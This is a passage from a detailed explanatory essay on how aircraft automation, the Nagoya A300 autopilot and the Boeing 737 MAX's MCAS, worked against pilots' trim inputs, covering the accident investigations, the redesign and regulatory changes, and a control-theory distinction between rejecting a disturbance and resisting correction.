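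Airbus let pilots overpower the autopilot without disconnecting it. It described this override as a safety device, required by the authorities, that allowed a pilot to regain control if the autopilot failed. In a message to airlines after the crash, it wrote that the override was for momentarily overcoming a "hard over", a fault that drives a control surface to its limit, and that a pilot who merely disliked what a working autopilot was doing should disconnect it. If disconnection were too easy, a pilot resting a firm hand on the column could disconnect the autopilot by accident just before touchdown. The 1993 bulletin lists fewer unwanted disconnections of this kind among its benefits.

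This reasoning supports letting the pilot overpower the autopilot's control of the elevator, but not letting the stabilizer keep trimming the other way. Even if the autopilot was faulty, the trim could still overcome the pilot's elevator input. From January 1991 the manual warned about the trim. But it described the override as protection against a failed autopilot while also instructing pilots not to work against the autopilot, and it did not explain how to recognise when an override was justified.

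France's accident investigation bureau, in comments printed with the Japanese report, emphasized basic flying more. Pilots learn early to disconnect any automation they don't understand, and the force on the column was strong and unusual. The manual's procedure for abnormal pitch also included gripping the trim wheel, which would disconnect the autopilot and let the pilots correct the trim without first working out the cause. The Helsinki crew had recovered by using the wheel.

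The crew at Nagoya had few other clues. Taiwan's representative pointed out that the cockpit was dark, the wheel and trim indicator were unlit, and the captain could not feel the column while the first officer was flying. The added thrust had already made the column heavier, which could hide the first effect of the trim. Airbus had originally designed a sound to warn of stabilizer movement in both manual and automatic flight. British regulators asked Airbus to reduce it near the end of automatic landings, but Airbus removed it whenever the autopilot was in command.

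The crew's training may have left gaps and also misled them. The first officer's simulator record from 1992 includes an exercise on misusing the autopilot in a go-around, marked as completed, but the investigators could not find out how the instructor had run it. The captain's checklist did not include the exercise. Taiwan's representative said that the simulator China Airlines used for refresher training moved the stabilizer the wrong way during an override, in the same direction as the pilot's push. A pilot who practised on it could have learned that pushing harder works. The investigators could not determine whether the simulator contributed to the accident.

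The crew made serious mistakes, but the earlier upsets are good evidence that the design mattered more. The French bureau stressed the particulars of each case, such as the Helsinki captain's illness and the Interflug pilots' previous experience in larger crews. Those circumstances may explain why the pilots pushed on the control column, but the stabilizer moved against them every time. The warnings in the manual had not prevented the Nagoya accident. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission also doubted that routine training could fully prepare crews for such emergencies, since people think less well under high stress. In June 1994, even the French bureau recommended a mandatory change that would disconnect the autopilot when a pilot overrode it in land or go-around mode.

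An incident at Paris Orly in September 1994 showed the limits of that remedy. The pilot of an A310 had switched off the autopilot but left the automatic thrust on. The crew trimmed nose-up by hand while pushing the column forward, and then the thrust rose. The nose reached 59° and the aircraft stalled before the crew recovered. The autopilot was already off, so a disconnection could not have helped. The warning had sounded for about ten seconds while the stabilizer moved, which suggests that a warning alone might not have saved Flight 140.

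### What changed, and what pilots still have to avoid

NTSB made three recommendations to the US regulator, the FAA, in August 1994:

- A-94-164 asked for immediate and recurrent training on the danger of opposing the autopilot in land or go-around mode.
- A-94-165 asked for an autopilot that disconnects when the pilot applies a specified input, at any height and in any mode.
- A-94-166 asked for an alert whenever the stabilizer moves, whatever commanded the movement.

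The NTSB argued that Boeing and Douglas aircraft already had several protections to keep the autopilot from trimming against the pilot. Some disconnected the autopilot when the pilot's elevator command differed from its own, and some had switches that cut the electric trim when the pilot moved the column the opposite way. The NTSB thought that either disconnecting the autopilot or alerting the pilots would probably have prevented the Nagoya accident.

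France ordered the 1993 modification in August 1994 and gave airlines 24 months to make it. The FAA gave American operators 60 days from November. Neither order covered the last 400 feet, so both fell short of A-94-165, although by 1996 France was preparing a further order for low heights. The French authorities and Airbus rejected an additional stabilizer alert, arguing that too many alarms also harm safety and that the new disconnection would prevent the problem. Certification rules later addressed the force needed to override autopilots in general.

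Other manufacturers' aircraft also had trouble when pilots moved the controls with the autopilot on. In 1999 the NTSB wrote about two upsets of the MD-11 airliner that happened this way. One, near Nagoya in June 1997, seriously injured four people. The NTSB was concerned about the warnings and training MD-11 pilots had received.

Current instructions for light-aircraft autopilots still describe trim that opposes the pilot. Garmin's *Overpowering Autopilot Servos*, a page from the avionics maker's online manual, defines overpowering as applying any pressure to the pitch controls while the autopilot is engaged. Even slight pressure can make the automatic trim run, and sustained pressure can drive it to its stop. The pilot then has to apply more force than expected after the autopilot disengages. Garmin tells pilots to avoid any force on the controls while the autopilot is engaged. To change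 pitch, a pilot therefore has to disconnect the autopilot or change its target before touching the controls.

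## How MCAS repeatedly undid the pilots' trim

MCAS moved the Boeing 737 MAX's stabilizer only while the pilots were flying by hand. Disconnecting the autopilot stopped its trim commands, but also met one of the conditions for MCAS to activate. A false angle-of-attack reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both crews trimmed the nose back up, but MCAS started trimming it down again about five seconds after they released the trim switches. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

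### What MCAS was for

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) explains that these engines would have made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in a few conditions, such as near a stall or in a tight turn. A column that gets lighter as the nose rises makes it easier to pull too far. MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down in these conditions, so the pilot had to pull harder to keep the nose up.

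Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT, 2019) writes in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* on Flight 610 that MCAS had a second purpose, which was to keep the MAX's handling so close to the previous model's that pilots needed no simulator training to change over. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA accepted this. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that crews would not encounter it in normal flight, and that they already had a procedure for a stabilizer that moved on its own.

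Boeing originally limited each MCAS command to 0.6° of stabilizer movement. Flight tests showed that MCAS needed more movement at low speed, where the tail surfaces are less effective, so in 2016 Boeing raised the low-speed limit to 2.5°. The high-speed limit stayed at about 0.65°. The stabilizer can move only 4.2° nose-down from level before it reaches its stop, so one low-speed command could use more than half of that range.

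### The original logic

As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS worked in seven steps:

1. MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully up and the angle of attack was above a threshold that varied with speed.
2. It took the angle of attack from one sensor. The MAX has a sensor vane on each side of the nose and two flight control computers, but only one computer ran MCAS on any flight, and it read only the vane on its own side.
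3. The computer used the angle of attack and the speed to calculate how far to move the stabilizer, up to 2.5°. It added this movement to the stabilizer's current position, whatever that was.
4. The trim motor moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27° per second, so a full activation took about nine seconds.
5. If the angle of attack fell far enough, MCAS moved the stabilizer back to where it had been and reset.
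6. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switch on the control wheel, MCAS stopped, and the stabilizer followed the pilot's command.
7. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset. If the measured angle of attack was still too high, it started again from step 3.

In a real approach to a stall, the angle of attack would fall as the pilot lowered the nose, and step 5 would remove the trim. Here the vane always read too high, so step 5 could not happen. MCAS would then move the stabilizer once and stop, unless a pilot used the trim switch. Any use of the switch, however short, reset MCAS and allowed another full activation. KNKT therefore lists stopping electric trim inputs as one of three ways the crew could have recovered. A pilot who did not know about MCAS had little reason to stop trimming, because trimming is the normal response to a heavy column.

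The reset rested on an assumption, which KNKT records, that pilots would use the switch to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim. If they did, each new activation would start from the same place. If they stopped short, the activations would add up. The cockpit indicator shows the stabilizer's position in units of one degree, with zero at full nose-down. Suppose an aircraft is in trim at 5.5 units and each activation moves the stabilizer by the full 2.5. A pilot who always trims back one unit too little would see these positions:

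| Activation | Before MCAS moves | After MCAS moves | After the pilot trims |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Second | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Third | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 2.5 | 0 | |

The fourth activation puts the stabilizer at its stop, even though the pilot has undone 60% of each of the first three. The pilots' switch also moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did when the flaps were up. On Flight 610, the captain trimmed for eight seconds and moved the stabilizer 1.6 units, or 0.2 units per second. At that rate, a pilot had to hold the switch for more than twelve seconds to undo a nine-second activation.

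### Why pulling the column did not stop it

Earlier 737s had the kind of protection the NTSB cited after the Nagoya accident. Column cutout switches blocked any electrical signal that would move the stabilizer nose-down while a pilot pulled the column back, or nose-up while a pilot pushed it forward.

MCAS could not work with this protection in place, because it had to move the stabilizer nose-down when a pilot approaching a stall would usually be pulling the column back. Boeing therefore modified the switches on the first officer's side so that the aft column cutout had no effect while MCAS was active but worked normally otherwise. On earlier 737s, pulling back against unwanted nose-down trim moved the elevator and also stopped the trim, but on the MAX the same pull moved the elevator without stopping MCAS.

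The pilots could still interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel. They could also stop it with either of the two stabilizer trim cutout switches behind the thrust levers, which cut power to the trim motor. This also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so they then had to move the stabilizer by turning a large wheel beside their seats.

### Lion Air Flight 610

The day before the accident, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read about 21° too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. Boeing had meant every MAX to display an alert when the two sensors disagreed, but a software error limited the alert to aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not bought.

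Flight 610 took off from Jakarta at 6:20 a.m. on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker began vibrating his control column to warn of a stall, and it continued for most of the flight. The captain's and first officer's instruments also showed different airspeeds and altitudes. MCAS stayed off until the flaps were fully up at 6:22:33, when automatic trim moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units in ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to come out again and trimmed nose-up for five seconds.

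Extending the flaps kept MCAS off for more than two and a half minutes, although nothing suggests that the crew knew this. Other automatic trim still moved the stabilizer during this time, mostly in bursts of one or two seconds. Then the flaps went back up, with no discussion on the cockpit voice recording. They were fully up at 6:25:27, and MCAS activated in the same second. The first six exchanges between MCAS and the captain went as follows:

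| Local time | MCAS trims nose-down | Captain trims nose-up | Trim recorded, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:25:27 | 2 seconds | 6 seconds | 6.19 |
| 6:25:40 | 6 seconds | 7 seconds, then 1 more | 4.67, then 6.27 |
| 6:26:00 | 7 seconds | 6 seconds | 5.59 |
| 6:26:17 | 4 seconds | 4 seconds | 5.6 |
| 6:26:29 | 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 5.0 |
| 6:26:45 | 3 seconds | 6 seconds | 5.83 |

In four of the five intervals between these activations, MCAS started again about five seconds after the captain released the switch. Over the six exchanges, MCAS trimmed for 25 seconds and the captain for 33. Because the captain's trim was slower, the two nearly cancelled and the stabilizer stayed close to where it needed to be. The captain kept countering MCAS for another four minutes, holding the aircraft near 5,000 feet.

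Meanwhile the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist and then read it aloud. The checklist did not address the trim, and one of its steps required the aircraft to be in trim and stable. The air traffic controller, who knew only that the flight had a control problem, gave the crew eight heading changes. The pilots had not declared an emergency, which would have given them priority.

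At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The captain did not mention the repeated nose-down trim or how much nose-up trim he had needed to offset it. KNKT could not determine why. He may have been too busy, may not have noticed how often he was trimming, or may have expected the first officer to feel the need to trim. The stabilizer was at 5.4 units when the next MCAS activation began.

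| Local time | MCAS trims nose-down | First officer trims nose-up | Trim recorded, in units | First officer's pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4, then 3.5 | |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 more | 2.9, then 3.4 | 65 pounds (29 kg) |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds (37 kg) |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds (42 kg) |
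| 6:31:53 | Until the recording ended | | | |

MCAS trimmed for 23 seconds in the first four of these activations, about as long as in the captain's six. The first officer trimmed for only 10 seconds and tried to hold the nose up by pulling. US rules allow a design to require a pull of up to 75 pounds for a short time, using both hands. The first officer exceeded that, and the aircraft still descended. (The table follows KNKT's history of the flight, but its analysis gives a higher peak of 103 pounds.)

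The first officer told the captain twice that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was arranging an altitude with the controller, answered that it was OK. About ten seconds later the aircraft was below 4,000 feet and descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea shortly afterwards.

Between the final retraction of the flaps and the end of the recording, MCAS commanded nose-down trim at least 26 times and the pilots trimmed nose-up at least 34 times. A brief press of the trim switch reset MCAS just as a long one did, but removed less of the nose-down trim. Pilots who repeated the flight in a Boeing simulator for KNKT also found that short trim inputs let the nose-down trim build up until they could not hold altitude by pulling on the column. After two full MCAS activations with no nose-up trim, one of them described the column as "too heavy".

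KNKT attributes part of the difference between the pilots to training, because the first officer's records included several remarks about difficulty handling the aircraft. But the captain also had several minutes to learn how much trim the aircraft needed. The first officer was working through a checklist when he was given control without an explanation, and he lost control within about a minute.

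### The flight the day before

The same aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the previous evening with the same faulty sensor. The captain had discussed the sensor replacement with an engineer before departure. When the stick shaker began, the captain compared the instruments, found that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat then warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold.

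The captain noticed that each time the first officer stopped trimming, the stabilizer moved nose-down a few seconds later. He treated this as a runaway stabilizer and cut power to the trim with the cutout switches, which ended the nose-down movements. A few minutes later he restored the power to see what would happen. The nose-down trim returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again, and the crew trimmed with the wheel for the rest of the flight.

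According to KNKT, MCAS activated 12 times in the 3 minutes and 40 seconds the crew took to reach this solution. The standard procedure for a runaway stabilizer was the right one, but pilots had learned to expect the continuous movement of a typical runaway. MCAS instead stopped when a pilot trimmed, waited five seconds and then moved the stabilizer again. The stick shaker may also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning.

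The next crew did not benefit from this discovery. The captain's entry in the maintenance log mentioned the disagreeing instruments and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches. A crew member had returned the switches to their normal position after landing. In a separate safety report, the captain wrote that the speed trim system was running in the wrong direction, but the airline's safety department did not acknowledge it until about two hours after Flight 610 crashed.

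The FAA initially took the earlier flight as evidence that an average crew with no prior knowledge could identify the failure and deal with it using existing procedures. One successful flight was weak support for that conclusion, and the next crew could not overcome the same failure. The earlier crew had a third pilot and a captain who knew about the recent sensor problem, and they still needed almost four minutes.

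### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

In November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency order requiring crews to use a revised runaway stabilizer procedure. The FAA listed the cockpit signs of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to use the cutout switches. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. Soon after take-off, the left angle-of-attack vane's reading rose to 74.5°, while the right vane's reading was 15.3°.

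According to KNKT's summary of preliminary findings by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau, the flight recorder showed four automatic nose-down commands but only three movements of the stabilizer. One command had no effect because the crew had moved the cutout switches, as the procedure required.

The preliminary Ethiopian report shows that the stabilizer started at 4.6 units and that the first two MCAS activations moved it to 0.4, despite a short nose-up input between them. The pilots trimmed back to 2.3 units and then cut power to the stabilizer trim motor. This stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer but also disabled the pilots' electric trim, while the stabilizer was still more than two units nose-down of where it had started.

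The captain asked the first officer to try trimming by hand, and the first officer reported that it was not working. Air loads had probably made the trim wheel too heavy to turn. Turning it moves the stabilizer against the force of the air on the tail, which grows with the square of the airspeed, and pulling the column back to hold the nose up adds to that force. Flight 302's engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying faster than its maximum operating speed.

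The FAA later required Boeing to analyse and test the forces on the wheel. Boeing validated its predictions in flight tests and used a mock-up of the wheels to measure how much force pilots could apply. The results showed that the system met the rules up to the maximum operating speed. Flight 302 was flying faster than that when the crew tried the wheel, so the results do not contradict the first officer's report.

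About half a minute before the end of the recording, the pilots made two brief electric trim inputs that moved the stabilizer nose-up, so power to the electric trim must have been on again. About five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer from 2.3 to 1.0 units. The aircraft dived and did not recover.

### The dispute over the crew's part

In their final report, published in December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators named the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause and said these had made the aircraft unrecoverable. The NTSB, which took part in the investigation because Boeing designed and built the aircraft in the United States, agreed that MCAS was a cause. But it published its own comments, objecting that the Ethiopian report neglected the crew's performance. It wanted the probable cause to include the pilots' inadequate use of electric trim and their management of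 thrust. The Ethiopian investigators attributed the sensor's failure to an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the vane.

The recorded trim positions support part of the NTSB's case. More nose-up trim before the crew cut power to the electric trim would have reduced the force needed on the column, and less thrust would have kept down the airspeed and the load on the manual trim wheel. Boeing had also said in its bulletin after the Lion Air accident that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the column force before moving the cutout switches.

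But the bulletin presented this step as optional. The crew identified the runaway and cut the power well under a minute after the first activation, much sooner than the Lion Air crew that survived, while the stick shaker was operating and the captain's side showed false airspeeds. So the NTSB is probably right that a crew could have saved the aircraft, but that does not make the crew an adequate safeguard. The FAA later decided that safe flight after a stabilizer failure must not depend on how quickly pilots carry out a procedure.

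### Assumed and actual responses

Boeing had assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It followed FAA guidance and assumed that pilots would recognise the movement, respond within three seconds and trim away the extra force on the column. KNKT compared these assumptions with the two Lion Air flights:

| Response | What Boeing assumed | Day before the accident | Flight 610 |
|---|---|---|---|
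| First opposing action | Within 3 seconds | Pull on the column after 2 to 3 seconds | Pull on the column in under 2 seconds |
| Electric trim | Prompt, and enough to remove the force | Not consistently enough | After 10 seconds the first time and 8 the second, and often too little later |
| Stabilizer trim cutout switches | Available but not necessary | After 3 minutes and 40 seconds | Never |

The pilots reacted as quickly as Boeing had assumed, but they pulled on the column, which did not stop MCAS. KNKT points out that they were responding to the growing force on the column rather than to MCAS itself, so it made sense for them to pull first and trim later. MCAS moves the stabilizer by 0.81° in three seconds. In the ten seconds before the captain of Flight 610 first trimmed, the stabilizer moved by 2.3 units.

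Boeing's simulator tests were unlikely to reveal these delays. The test pilots felt the column get heavier and saw the trim wheel turn, but they did not experience the stick shaker or conflicting instrument readings that a failed sensor would also cause. Boeing tested the original 0.6° movement but did not repeat the tests for the 2.5° movement at low speed, because it judged that the high-speed case was more severe and that its earlier results still applied.

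Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and concluded that several would be no worse than one, because the pilots would trim each one out. The safety assessment relied on the same assumption as the software's reset, and Boeing never tested what would happen if pilots trimmed only part of the way back.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes an earlier simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation. The pilot considered the result "catastrophic".

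Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels. Under that rating, Boeing did not have to trace which single faults could trigger MCAS, and it could rely on one angle-of-attack sensor. KNKT concluded that a "hazardous" rating, one level higher, would generally have meant using two.

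## Whether MCAS was rejecting a disturbance, and what its redesign changed

For several minutes, the captain of Lion Air Flight 610 and MCAS nearly cancelled each other's trim, much as the occupant and the furnace cancelled each other's heat. In the accidents, MCAS was responding to a false measurement that the pilots' trim could not correct. The common description of MCAS as a regulator fighting its pilots applies better to MCAS with a working sensor, which opposed a pilot's pull near a stall, though even then it fits only partly.

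### What the pilots' trim did to the measurement

The furnace cut back because the portable heater warmed the thermostat. If the thermostat's thermometer were instead stuck at 50°F with the dial at 68°F, the furnace would run without stopping. An occupant who opened a window to cool the room would be working against the furnace, but the furnace would not run any harder because of the window.

With a failed vane, MCAS was closer to the stuck thermometer. The vane on Flight 610 still rose and fell with the real angle of attack, but its constant error kept the reading above MCAS's threshold no matter how the pilots trimmed. On both accident flights, MCAS would have started even if the pilots had never touched the trim switch.

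MCAS also had no set point that it was trying to reach. It made one movement and stopped, even if the measured angle was still far above the threshold, whereas integral action would have continued. The autopilot at Nagoya did keep trimming, and a change in the circumstances would have affected the two systems differently:

| Change | Autopilot on China Airlines Flight 140 | MCAS with a failed vane |
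|---|---|---|
| The pilot keeps up the input for longer | More opposing trim, until the stabilizer reaches its stop | A new activation, as after a short input |
| The pilot makes no input | A normal automatic climb | One nose-down movement, then no more |
| The aircraft has a better sensor | No difference | No activation |

MCAS kept reactivating because it reset whenever the pilot released the trim switch. Fehrm (2020), in *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, traces this rule to Speed Trim, the older 737 function that Boeing extended to create MCAS. Speed Trim moves the stabilizer when the aircraft departs from the speed it is trimmed for. A pilot who trims again is choosing a new balance, so it makes sense for Speed Trim to restart from there. But MCAS cannot determine from trimming whether the aircraft is still near a stall. Fehrm argues that MCAS should have reset only once the angle of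 attack had fallen below the threshold, and that the accidents would not have happened if it had.

Fehrm is probably right, as long as the pilots kept their electric trim on. One full activation from Flight 302's starting position of 4.6 units would have left the stabilizer at 2.1, slightly further nose-down than the 2.3 units at which the crew cut power to the trim motor and then could not trim by hand. So even one activation could have left a crew unable to recover the trim if they switched off the motor too early. With the motor on and no second activation, they could have trimmed back to 4.6 units in about twelve seconds.

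The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) attributes the unsafe design to weaknesses in Boeing's safety assessment, which failed to identify the risk of relying on a single angle-of-attack vane. On the accident flights, either a second vane or a better rule for resetting MCAS would probably have been enough to prevent the crashes. The two measures protect against different failures, and the redesign includes both.

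### Where the description fits

When the angle-of-attack vane is working, a pilot who pulls back on the column can raise the measured angle of attack past the threshold and trigger MCAS. MCAS then counteracts the increase that the pilot caused.

MCAS only partially opposes the pilot's pull. It does not bring the angle of attack back to the threshold, and a pilot who pulls harder can still raise the nose. In this respect, MCAS resembles a weak proportional controller. EASA's flight tests confirmed that MCAS has only a limited effect on stability, and that the aircraft is stable and can land safely without it.

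The pilots of Flight 610 also could hardly have told a false measurement from a regulator that was opposing them. In both cases the trim wheel turns the wrong way and the control column gets heavier. If a pilot had stopped trimming as a test, MCAS would have trimmed the nose down once more before stopping for good, and that last movement would have looked like proof that the automation was overpowering the pilot's inputs.

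"Fighting the pilots" is therefore a fair description of what the crews experienced, and of what MCAS was meant to do near a stall, but treating it as the explanation for the accidents leads to the wrong repair. At Nagoya, the autopilot was commanding a climb that the pilots did not want. A second sensor would not have helped; the autopilot needed to disconnect when the pilot pushed the column forward. The same rule would have made MCAS useless, because MCAS had to keep working while the pilot pulled back, which is also why Boeing had to disable the aft column cutout.

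### Checking the angle of attack

Boeing kept MCAS and its normal activation thresholds. According to the FAA, the MAX does not meet the handling rules without MCAS or a comparable system, and Boeing had not presented an alternative. The new software gives each flight control computer the readings from both vanes. If the readings differ by more than 5.5° for a set time after the flaps have come up, the computer switches off MCAS and Speed Trim for the rest of the flight. A SPEED TRIM FAIL light comes on, but the crew does not have to act.

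The 5.5° limit is a compromise, because a much tighter one would switch off MCAS when nothing was wrong. The two vanes sit on opposite sides of the nose, so the air can reach them at slightly different angles during a manoeuvre, and each sensor has its own mechanical and electrical tolerances. On the accident flights, the vanes disagreed by about 21° and 59°, far more than the limit.

If the two angle-of-attack vanes disagree, one is wrong, but the disagreement alone does not show which. Boeing could simply have MCAS switch off in that case because the aircraft flies safely without it. A function essential to safe flight would need a way to identify the working sensor and keep operating.

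Boeing also added a filter for errors too small for the comparison to detect, such as a vane that oscillates. The computer uses the median of the two current readings and its previous result. Suppose one vane reads a steady 4° while the other swings between 2° and 6°. Once the result reaches 4°, it stays there, because 4° is always the middle value.

The comparison can't catch every bad reading. Two vanes that were wrong by similar amounts would pass it. If the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one vane's circuit, it discards that reading, and MCAS relies on the other vane alone. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and the new limits would restrict any resulting activation to a single command.

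Another new condition guards against some of the same failures without comparing the vanes. MCAS now starts only if the measured angle rises from below the threshold to above it while the flaps are up and a pilot is flying by hand. The failed vanes on both accident flights were already reading high before the flaps were up, so this condition alone would probably have kept MCAS from starting on either flight.

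### Limiting how far MCAS can go

MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold. It resets when the angle has fallen far enough below the threshold, as Fehrm describes. The pilots' trim switch still interrupts MCAS but no longer resets it, so Boeing removed the five-second wait. The total nose-down movement during one period of high angle of attack has a limit that depends on the speed and is never more than 2.5°.

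These changes remove the build-up that occurred when a pilot trimmed back too little. In the earlier example, where the pilot always stopped one unit short, MCAS would now move the stabilizer from 5.5 to 3.0 units and the pilot would trim it back to 4.5. MCAS would then not move it nose-down again until the angle of attack had fallen and risen again.

Separate activations could still add up, so Boeing included a further limit. The computer stores the stabilizer's position at the first activation and compares it with the current position. If the difference becomes too large, the computer switches off MCAS and Speed Trim for the rest of the flight. It discards the stored position after one minute on autopilot, or after five consecutive minutes of manual flight below the threshold. The FAA does not expect this limit to be reached, because the other changes should stop MCAS first.

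Boeing chose the limit so that pilots could keep the aircraft level and still manoeuvre using only the control column. That suits the way the Lion Air crews responded, since they pulled back on the column before they trimmed.

The new software still bypasses the aft column cutout during an MCAS activation, so pulling back on the column does not stop MCAS from trimming the nose down. The redesign reduced MCAS's authority to trim against the pilot and made a false activation much less likely.

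### Treating the pilot's trim as a new reference

The pilot's trim used to reset MCAS, and now sets the position to which MCAS later returns the stabilizer.

Suppose the stabilizer is at 5.5 units as the aircraft slows towards a stall:

1. MCAS trims 1 unit nose-down, to 4.5.
2. The pilot interrupts and trims up to 5.1.
3. The angle of attack is still rising after the pilot releases the switch, so MCAS uses the remaining 1.5 units of its allowance and moves the stabilizer to 3.6.
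4. The pilot lowers the nose and the angle falls. MCAS removes the 1.5 units it added after the pilot's input, and the stabilizer returns to 5.1.

The pilot's choice of 5.1 units is now the set point to which the stabilizer returns, but MCAS can still move the stabilizer away from 5.1 while the angle of attack is high and rising. A pilot who wants no more nose-down trim has to keep using the trim switch, lower the angle of attack or cut power to the stabilizer's motor.

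Boeing also made MCAS more accurate at removing its own nose-down trim. A pilot recovering from a high angle of attack usually pushes the column forward, and the column cutout then blocks nose-up trim. This can interrupt MCAS while it is removing its trim, which could leave some of that trim in place at the end of the manoeuvre. The new software accounts for the interruption and finishes removing the trim when the cutout allows it.

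### What the regulators checked and where they differed

The review also found ways the stabilizer could run away that did not involve the vanes. A rare fault in a flight control computer could command the wrong trim, and safe flight would then have depended on how fast the pilots reacted. Each computer now checks the other's trim commands against its own calculation and blocks them if the two disagree for a total of one second. The FAA also found that some of the stabilizer's wiring did not meet its separation rules. EASA warned that a failure in one wire bundle could move the stabilizer without a command, and Boeing separated the wires.

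The runaway stabilizer checklist now also covers stabilizer movement that is inappropriate for the flight conditions, not just continuous movement, so it would apply to the stop-and-start pattern of the original MCAS. Pilots must memorize the steps for controlling the speed and for using electric trim, previously optional, to reduce the force on the column. The checklist also includes a note that slowing down makes the manual trim wheel easier to turn.

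The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020. It had commissioned a panel of experts who had taken no part in the MAX's original certification. In the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), the panel found the new design compliant and safe, but left some tasks for after the return to service. One was for Boeing to find a longer-term way to give the airspeed disagreement alert the right priority, because a failed vane can produce several alerts at once.

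EASA made its own assessment and accepted the redesign in January 2021. It concluded that no single failure in the flight control system or its sensors could now cause a runaway like those in the accidents. Its remaining differences with the FAA concerned what else a false reading might do:

- **Stick shaker:** EASA's procedure allowed pilots to silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. The FAA's summary of its own revised checklist includes no such step.
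- **Precision approaches:** EASA prohibited a class of approach that demands very accurate navigation, known as RNP AR, because simulator tests of sensor failures had not fully met its objective.
- **Autopilot near the ground:** EASA set the autopilot's minimum height on the assumption that pilots need one second to recognise a failure. The original European approval had assumed half a second.

EASA's restrictions were a reasonable response to the accidents, in which the crews struggled with several misleading indications at once. Switching off MCAS removes the most dangerous effect of a failed vane, but the pilots still have to work out which instruments to trust. EASA's simulator sessions showed that the original procedure for unreliable airspeed gave the crew too much work.

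### Further angle-of-attack safeguards

EASA therefore got Boeing to agree to improve the angle-of-attack system, first on the 737 MAX 10 and then on aircraft already in service. The US Congress later wrote similar requirements into law. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) names two improvements: a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" and a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings.

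A synthetic angle of attack is a computer's estimate from other flight measurements. When the two vanes disagree, it can help identify the faulty one by serving as a third source. Shutting off a false warning removes the noise and vibration that made the Lion Air crews' work harder, but it does not correct the reading.

The law tied its deadlines to the certification of the MAX 10, which had run years late. The FAA (2026) announced the approval of the smaller MAX 7 first, on 3 August 2026, and said that it had required updates to the flight-control software and the crew alerting system. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the MAX 10's approval followed on 20 October and included the enhanced angle-of-attack system.

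That approval set two deadlines. From October 2027, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX that lacks the improvements. From October 2029, nobody may operate a MAX without them under US law. The manufacturer has to pay for the improvements, according to the FAA's December 2025 notice to airlines, *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*.

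Approval elsewhere was still under way in early December 2026. Johnsson and Slutsken (2026), in *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*, report that Canada's regulator expected to approve the MAX 10 within weeks, which would allow the first delivery, to WestJet. The FAA had told airlines to expect Boeing's instructions for installing the new hardware on older models once the MAX 10 was certified. Until an airline installs that hardware, a failed vane on an older model should switch off MCAS but can still set off a false stick-shaker warning.

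## The difference between rejecting a disturbance and resisting correction

MCAS and the Nagoya autopilot both worked against their pilots, but neither interfered with the switches that stopped it. MCAS repeatedly undid the pilots' trim but did not stop them from cutting power to the trim motor. The autopilot at Nagoya trimmed against the first officer's push, yet it disconnected when the first officer switched it off.

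### Three things an operator may try to change

A person who disagrees with a controller can try to change the controlled variable, the set point, or whether the controller runs. An office worker can try to change the temperature by plugging in a heater, change the set point by turning the thermostat's dial, or turn the thermostat off at its switch. A controller that counteracts the heater is rejecting a disturbance. A controller resists correction when it acts to prevent people from changing its set point, modifying it, or switching it off.

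The distinction depends on where the person's action enters the control loop, not on what the person intends. The first officer at Nagoya meant the push on the column as a correction, but it entered the autopilot's control loop as a disturbance. Although the autopilot overcame the push, it was not resisting correction in the sense used here.

The distinction does not excuse the design, but matters mostly for how to repair it. If a machine is rejecting a disturbance, its designers can help the operator by making the dial or the switch easier to reach, or by having a hard push operate the switch, as Airbus did. If the machine also opposes changes to the dial and the switch, adding another button may not help, because the machine may oppose that too.

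### Powers's test for the controlled variable

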